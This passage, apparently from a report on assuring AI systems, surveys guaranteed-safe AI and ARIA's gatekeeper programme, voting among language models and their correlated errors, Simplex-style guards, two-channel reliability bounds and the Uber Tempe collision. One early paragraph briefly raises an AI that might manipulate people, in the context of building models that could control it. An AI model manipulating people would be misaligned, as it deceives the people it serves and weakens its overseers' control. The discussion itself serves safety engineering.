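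Martinez Suñe, who also replied to Dickson, says the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description but leaves the main difficulty. The overall risk is bounded only by

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(model is wrong)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but engineers see a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, the bound is still about 1 percent. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that a world model only moves the problem, and would rather researchers study specific threats directly.

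A world model can be an overapproximation, which includes everything the real world might do along with some things it can't, just as the upper bound of 2 safely included the true maximum of 1. But if the model allows too much, no useful plan will pass. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. A harder challenge from the same discussion is how to overapproximate human psychology for an AI that might manipulate people. For a drone or a power controller, engineers can measure the physics and add a margin for error. Nobody has a comparable model of how people respond to persuasion, so the critics have the better case there.

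The approach's main public funder, the British government research agency ARIA, has since changed direction. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so funding a team to develop specialised ones seemed much less valuable. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reports that the agency moved £18 million from that work to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

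The programme now focuses on verifying what AI produces, starting with cybersecurity. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. Software is better suited to proof than a human body or a crowd because its behaviour follows from written code. People still have to specify what the code should do. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on those specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proving.

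## Voting among several models or runs

Engineers can run several models on the same input and compare the outputs, even though verifiers can't yet prove useful properties of large language models. Running several models is a form of redundancy, one of the oldest methods in safety engineering. Many aircraft, for example, carry several flight-control computers so that the crew keeps control if one fails.

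The failures of two components are independent if

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If each component fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. With three components and a majority vote, the system fails only if at least two components fail. If their failures are independent and each has probability p, the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about three in a million when p is 0.001. For a single component, supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes 1,000 times as much testing as supporting one in 1,000. Redundancy seems to give the lower rate for roughly the price of the higher one, but only if the failures are independent.

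The assumption that components fail independently is reasonable for parts that wear out but false for copies of one program, because an input that exposes a fault in one copy exposes it in all of them. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming to deal with this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and decides the output by majority vote.

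### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program, part of an imaginary missile-defence system, had to check 15 mostly geometric conditions on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs.

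The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

Not every set of programs will overlap so much. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and colleagues, in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced coincident failures.

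### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models in five agent programs and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input test, 27 of those 48 versions had no failures, and the worst had 10,469.

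Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of that 115 comes from the worst version, which failed so often that its failures would frequently coincide with others by chance. The gap is much wider within a single language. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

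The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses them, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circle through all three a radius of 13. A version with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

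Using different languages and developers gave little protection against shared failures. Among the 21 versions that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs consisted of versions from different agent programs.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
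|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The researchers call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their averages overstate the benefit, because the worst version produced 56 percent of all single-version failures, and almost any two other versions would outvote it. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures each. The published figures imply that voting among those 47 would lower the average only to between 112 and 140. If all 48 versions had failed independently at their individual rates, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

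Voting protected well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that several programs shared. The voting groups that failed at all averaged 416 failures, about as many as a typical faulty program. However, the experiment covers only one specification, and its random inputs don't represent any real operational profile.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Almeida and colleagues explain that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

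Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a given development process fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs in use, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In every case in the table, a single program fails on one input in 1,000, but the cases differ in how those failures are spread across inputs.

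| Difficulty of the inputs | Probability that two programs both fail |
|---|---|
| Every input has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 input in 100 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 input in 500 has a 50% chance, the rest none | 1 in 2,000 |

In the last row, a second program only halves the failure rate.

Almeida and colleagues studied a programming exercise with this kind of hard input. The program receives two whole numbers and must find the longest sequence of a certain kind that starts from any number between them. The researchers tested thousands of old human solutions on 5,000 pairs of numbers, and about 43 percent of the solutions failed on 3,725 of the pairs. Exactly 3,725 pairs have the larger number first, so the programmers whose solutions failed probably assumed that the smaller number would always come first. Programs written by commercial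 language models failed on the same pairs about 2.5 percent of the time.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to two different development processes, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and a pair does better than independence predicts. This is the argument for deliberately using different methods instead of just separate teams.

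Almeida and colleagues tested this by pairing human programs with programs from 14 language models, assuming a system that fails only if both programs fail. If programs fail on one input in 10,000 on average, and fail independently, a pair would be 10,000 times more reliable than a single program. In the exercise with the two numbers, pairs of human programs were 168 times more reliable, pairs of language-model programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times. Some mixed pools did better than independence would predict. The largest gains are uncertain because such reliable pools contain few faulty programs, so a single kind of fault can dominate the result. The advantage also varied by task, and in an exercise on factorials, human pairs beat language-model pairs at the highest reliability levels.

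### Voting over runs of one model

An engineer can also run one model several times and take the most common answer. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the runs vary independently, through sampling and other randomness, but share the same θ for each question. Voting removes the randomness and leaves the model's usual answer. The two agents described earlier both have 90 percent accuracy. A majority vote over five runs would raise Agent B, which has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, to 99 percent, but would leave Agent A, which always fails the same tasks, at 90 percent.

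Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how close real models are to Agent A. They gave 15 openly available models Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. They split each model's error into a part common to all its answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. The common part made up a median of 91 percent of the variance.

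A standard formula converts that share, ρ, into the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 30 answers and a ρ of 0.906, the result is 1.1. Averaging 30 runs reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the errors on each question had been independent and had no common direction. When copies of a model read one another's estimates and revised their own for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93 percent but the common error stayed the same, so their agreement was little evidence that they were right.

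These models were small and answered the questions badly, often missing the true value by a factor of more than 100. Repeated runs help more when a model usually answers correctly.

### A million steps without an error

Occasional slips are the main problem in long tasks, where a single wrong step can ruin everything after it. Even if a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing a million steps without an error is practically zero.

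Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, voted on every step. In their method, called first-to-ahead-by-k voting, the system keeps asking for answers until one has k more votes than any other. If there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The formula follows from a symmetry between right and wrong votes. Flipping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such sequence, so it is also the odds of a wrong decision against a right one.

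At p = 0.99, each increase of one in k makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer.

| k | Chance of deciding a step wrongly | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

The k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a little more computation per step than short ones.

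Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had failed within a few hundred moves. The researchers instead made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each vote on each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. With k set to 3, the system made every move correctly.

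This success depended on errors being nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. A few moves in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted responses tended to occur alongside repeated mistakes, so they discarded those responses instead of trying to extract an answer from them.

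The puzzle is an unusually favourable case for voting. A short conventional program can solve it, and the prompt contained the strategy. Two answers match only if they name the same move and the same resulting position, which is a more exact test than most written answers allow.

### When most votes are wrong

The same kind of voting failed on a different puzzle that took fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces on a line must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also put the strategy in the prompt and used first-to-ahead-by-3 voting on each move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of attempts with 11 pieces a side, 16 percent with 12, and none with 13.

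The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. If p is 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23 percent chance of winning at k = 3 and under 2 percent at k = 10. As with Agents A and B, you can't tell from an average error rate whether voting will help.

Pushkin and Abbé had more success when they asked the model to look further ahead. If the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counted these predictions as votes on the disputed move. With 13 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 percent. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move because the error leads to a contradiction later. But the system uses this procedure only when the first votes disagree,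 so it doesn't catch unanimous mistakes.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests mixing models instead of repeating one.

### Different models, similar errors

Mixing models helps less than you would expect from their number, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

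Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when a key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error.

In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, and the vote scored 84.3 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

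The score was low partly because of correlation and partly because the vote gave equal weight to models whose accuracies ranged from 58 to 90.5 percent. The vote beat the models' average accuracy of about 75 percent, but 15 models with that average and independent errors would have scored about 98 percent.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't extract them. The questions had four options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

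In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its theoretical benefit voting delivers in programming. They generated solutions to 224 contest problems with 12 models and discarded those that failed three basic tests. Single solutions were fully correct 88 percent of the time, votes of three 90 percent and votes of five 91 percent. The gain from voting was 43 to 44 percent of what independent failures would have given, and only 24 to 27 percent when all the versions came from one model. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination beat the best single model, though the researchers didn't test the largest models of the time.

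Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail the same tests more often than their failure counts would predict. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they gave the same wrong answer. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same input but give the same wrong answer whenever they do. Both measures matter for a system that stops when its components disagree, because an error gets through only if the models fail on the same input and in the same way.

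Designers can make voting somewhat more accurate by choosing models that differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program compressed two models' texts together. Pairs whose texts compressed poorly together tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Votes among five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among other groups of equally capable models.

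Adding more models doesn't remove the common errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved this for yes-or-no questions under the assumption that each model's errors depend partly on a hidden difficulty that all the models share. If every model has error rate ε and the hidden scores behind their errors have correlation ρ, the error rate of even an infinitely large group is

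Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε at 10 percent and ρ at 0.5, it never falls below 3.5 percent. The exact value depends on the assumption that the hidden scores follow a bell curve, so the formula is a poor basis for claims about very rare failures.

### Measuring dependence

To measure dependence, engineers have to run all the components on the same inputs and record which ones fail on each, because separate tests give only the individual failure rates. If two components fail on F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. Two independent components that each fail 20 of 1,000 tests would share 0.4 failures on average, so ten shared failures would be clear evidence of dependence. Nogueira and colleagues found significantly more shared failures than expected in 66 percent of pairs on ordinary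 inputs and 72 percent on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

The correlation coefficient ρ between two components' failures gives the rate at which they fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the individual failure rates. The table applies it to two components with equal rates.

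| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 11 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 101 in a million |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 301 in a million |

When components are unreliable, a small correlation between them hardly matters, and improving each component often helps more than reducing the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

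When two components are reliable, how often they fail together depends almost entirely on the correlation between their failures. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. A correlation that small is also very hard to rule out by testing. In 3,000 shared tests, the expected number of joint failures is 0.003 under independence and 0.03 at a correlation of 0.01, so testers would almost certainly see none in either case.

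### What a designer may claim

Without evidence about how failures depend on each other, a designer can rely only on limits that hold however the failures overlap. Two components can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. If their failure rates are 10 and 5 percent, the joint rate would be 0.5 percent under independence but may be as high as 5 percent. A majority vote of three could fail more often than a single component. If each component fails with probability p, the vote could fail with probability up to 1.5p, because exactly two components might fail together whenever any fail.

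To claim more, a designer has to test the combined system and count its failures, as Pai proposed for complete approaches to a sign. This test does not require assuming that the components fail independently, because the count includes any failures they share. To support a joint failure rate of one in 100,000, the pair must complete 300,000 representative demands without failing together, 100 times as many as each component needs to support a rate of one in 1,000.

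Knowing how the components work can give a further reason to expect few shared failures. Fog blinds a camera but hardly affects radar, so a fault tree can treat fog as a cause of failure for the camera but not the radar. But this reasoning covers only the causes that someone has listed. It could miss a pedestrian in a mascot costume, whom both sensors' networks might fail to recognize if developers trained them on recordings from the same streets. The reasoning is even less useful for two language models, because nobody can list the causes of their errors. A claim that they rarely fail together therefore needs as much testing as a claim that a single model fails equally rarely.

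## Guarding the component with a simpler checker

Two components that do the same job tend to fail on the same hard cases, but a guard does a different and easier job. For example, a guard that doesn't drive the car might only check whether the car can still stop in time. Such a program may be simple enough for engineers to examine completely.

### Two views of where the assurance belongs

In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "dependability perspective", engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned model. They assume that it will sometimes fail, surround it with guards and backups, and focus on gathering evidence that those work. Much of this is runtime verification, or checking a safety property on the cases that arise during operation. A small program may be able to tell whether the model's next command is safe, even though nobody can show that its commands are safe for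 every possible input.

The principle predates learned models and also applies to people. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Too much morphine can kill, and nobody can verify how a patient in pain will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

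The opposing "trustworthiness perspective" bases assurance on the model itself, citing careful training, testing, fine-tuning and built-in restrictions. There is a good case for this view, because a guard handles only the hazards its designers thought of and often responds crudely, while a better model prevents trouble earlier and more smoothly. Waymo's injury-crash record also shows that miles driven can provide strong evidence of safety for a car that relies on learned perception, without a proof about any guard.

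Bloomfield and Rushby reply that making a model more reliable is different from justifying a limit on how often it fails. They also complain that developers' evidence often doesn't match the harm at stake. Some developers speak of existential risk, which would call for more rigour than aircraft software does, but offer tests and attacks by hired experts as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby still accept that both views have merit, since many guards can't work without learned perception.

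### The Simplex design

The best-known guarded design is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe how it works:

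1. An advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well but has no guarantee, and it may contain a neural network.
2. Engineers write a much simpler baseline controller and prove that it keeps the system safe from every state in a certain set, called the recoverable region.
3. A switching rule repeatedly checks whether the system is about to leave that region. If so, it hands control to the baseline controller.

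The system stays safe because it starts in a recoverable state, the rule never lets the advanced controller take it out of the recoverable region, and the baseline controller can keep it safe from anywhere inside that region. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller can be opaque, stochastic or wrong.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The baseline controller does nothing but brake, with deceleration b after a delay τ, so the car needs a distance of

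D(v) = vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop. Comparing d with D(v) isn't quite enough, because the advanced controller will stay in charge until the next check, Δ seconds later, and might accelerate at the car's maximum rate a. The rule therefore lets it continue only if

d − vΔ − ½aΔ² ≥ D(v + aΔ)

In this example, the speed is 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the delay is 0.2 seconds, braking is 7 m/s², acceleration is at most 3 m/s², and the checker runs ten times a second.

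| Gap now | Smallest gap at the next check | Stopping distance then, at worst | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 38.0 m | 33.5 m | Continue |
| 36 m | 34.0 m | 33.5 m | Continue |
| 34 m | 32.0 m | 33.5 m | Brake |

If the car is still doing 20 metres a second when the gap is 34 metres, it stops in 32.6 metres, with 1.4 to spare.

The proof depends on the numbers it assumes, such as the car's braking rate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², it would need 61 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h. Engineers can use the wet-road figure everywhere, but the guard would then take over at 65 metres even on dry roads.

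Simplex is generally too cautious. Engineers usually find the recoverable region by calculating every state the system could reach, rounding outwards where the exact answer is too hard to compute. The rounding errors accumulate, so the proved region is smaller than the real one and the rule switches more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem during operation. When the rule blocks a command, their system tries to prove that the baseline controller could have recovered from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state to the region and allows the command next time. If it fails, the system looks for a short sequence of actions that would lead back to the region. They also point out that many papers on Simplex assume a correct baseline controller, and that the safety guarantee doesn't hold without proof that the controller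 is correct.

A guard can also reject or alter individual commands, for example by limiting the car's speed, while leaving the advanced controller in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this shielding.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the Simplex idea, though neither of its controllers is a learned model. The normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the backup could keep it stable.

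### What a guard adds to the failure rate

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much reliability a designer can claim from adding a guard. Sizewell B prompted the work. It is a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

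Let p be the probability that the primary system fails on a demand. Let q be the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system fails only if both fail, and a perfect guard never does. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(primary fails and guard is imperfect) = p × q

The inequality is conservative because it treats an imperfect guard as one that fails every time the primary does.

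The multiplication is valid because whether the guard is imperfect depends on how it was built and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Learning that the guard has a flaw somewhere doesn't tell an engineer whether the primary system will fail on a particular demand. Two failure rates can't be multiplied this way, because each component's chance of failure depends on the demand, and the same demands are often hard for both.

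If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. Supporting that bound by testing the pair would take 100 times as many failure-free tests as supporting the figure for p.

The value of q is harder to defend. It is a judgement, based on proofs, analysis and clean tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them. Both systems may also share a sensor, or a mistaken idea of what safety requires. Allowing a probability C for such common causes, the bound becomes

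C + (1 − C) × p × q

If C is one in 100,000, the total in the example is about two in 100,000. Improving both p and q to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

Assessors may also worry that their opinions of p and q are linked, since a failure of the primary system might make them doubt the guard's requirements too. Littlewood and Povyakalo get round this with a method they describe as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95 percent sure that p is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent sure that q is too, can be at least 85 percent sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

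A guard that contains a learned classifier does not improve this bound. The classifier certainly makes some mistakes, so q is 1 and the bound is just p. Even a perfect guard doesn't help much if it gets its information from the same network as the primary system. If that network overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, both systems miss that pedestrian, and C is at least one in 1,000.

### Guards that don't need learned perception

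Some guards can work with conventional instruments alone. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace, a "geofence". A conventional navigation system supplies the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft leaves the geofence. Engineers can confine many robots to a virtual cage in the same way.

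Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. An automated shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own enclosed track.

Language-model agents can have guards of this kind too. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's operating rules into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive, and restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. An airline could use a few lines of ordinary code to block any refund larger than the fare, or any booking change before the identity check. Checking whether a customer's story justifies an exception is much harder, because that requires understanding the conversation.

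A car on a public street has the same difficulty with its surroundings. The braking check is trivial once d is known, but the guard must first detect what is ahead. Conventional software can do this crudely with radar, as some emergency braking systems do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against collisions from the side at intersections.

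The alternative is a guard with learned perception and a simpler task. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and predict where each will go. The guard might only have to detect that something is there and leave a generous margin around it. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to produce good evidence that such a guard is easier to trust, even though its task is simpler.

### The Uber collision

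The 2018 collision in Tempe shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software labelled the woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The first label came from a radar detection and the rest came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
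|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

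Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of which way the object was moving and guessed a path from the label. It expected a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, to continue along that lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car detected her more than four seconds before it predicted that she would be in its way.

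The published speeds and limits show how much this mattered. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres from the collision point and could have stopped within those limits in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was just over 20 metres away and needed about 40. A correct braking check at the earlier moment could have prevented the collision, but only if the software had known she was about to enter the lane.

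Three safeguards might still have helped, but all of them failed or were switched off. When Uber's software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear of false alarms. After that second it still didn't brake hard, because its designers had not allowed hard braking that could soften a collision but not prevent it. The emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, was inactive during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The third safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down.

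Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even if braking can't prevent the collision.

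A second system with general knowledge of the world might catch some perception errors. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car on a freeway detects a bicycle that is really a picture on the back of a lorry, and a reasoning program rejects it because bicycles aren't allowed there. But people sometimes end up on freeways. A guard that discards whatever breaks the rules of the road would repeat the mistake in Tempe, where the designers had left out pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. Such a check is safer if it can add possible hazards but never remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby also give an example of this safer use, in which a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears and the program could infer that something the car hasn't detected is blocking the view, such as a white lorry against pale clouds.

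### False alarms and layers of guards

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even if its solution was not. A guard that makes ten checks a second and wrongly brakes on one check in a million will make a needless emergency stop every 28 hours. If a real emergency requires the guard to brake once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless stops for each necessary one, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 20 metres during a one-second wait. The guard would have to start its check that much earlier.

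Adding a guard can also increase false alarms, because either system can now trigger a shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count needless interventions as failures with their own consequences and include them in the system's total risk.

Designers who suppress false alarms may suppress real ones as well. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. The one in charge calculated the right commands, but a fault stopped it from sending them. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely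 in Amsterdam.

They also argue that a monitor should check whether every engine's tank has enough fuel, which would have revealed the problem. One that compared the fuel computer's calculations with its specification would have found nothing wrong.

Extra layers can make interventions rarer and gentler. Nuclear power stations usually have a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system needs very strong assurance, and it rarely has to act because the limitation system usually corrects problems first. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. If the main system identified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, a simple emergency guard would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception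 could change lanes first, "just in case". This layer doesn't need strong assurance, because safety still depends on the emergency guard.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by giving each guard a narrower job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", with a separate guard for each. In slow traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, a guard would need to detect obstacles further ahead and could slow the car gently. The system must then detect which conditions apply. Satellite positioning can show that the car is on a freeway, but the National Academies warn that a learned detector for fog or rain will also make mistakes. The Academies also recommend that a car slow down when it can't identify something ahead. This makes the guard's job much easier, because halving the speed in the earlier example from 20 to 10 metres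 a second reduces the stopping distance from 33 metres to 9.

### When stopping isn't safe

Emergency braking works as a fallback because a stationary car is usually safer than a moving one. But a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

Some aircraft subsystems have a monitor that raises an alarm when it detects unsafe behaviour, and the rest of the aircraft then stops using the faulty subsystem's output. Losing the output is better than using a wrong one only if another subsystem can take over, because an aircraft can't stop in flight. On the Boeing 777, the backup controller can continue to fly the aircraft.

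Finding a safe fallback can be as hard as building the guard. A hospital system that rejects a doubtful treatment recommendation leaves the patient untreated, which may be worse than following the recommendation. An agent that handles files is easier to guard because it can usually wait and ask. The guard must act before any irreversible step, such as permanently deleting a shared document.

### People as guards

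Many designs rely on a person to catch the component's errors. Uber told its operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the steering wheel and take over in an emergency, but this worked poorly on the night of the collision. The NTSB analysed the video and found that the operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The operator looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up only in the last second.

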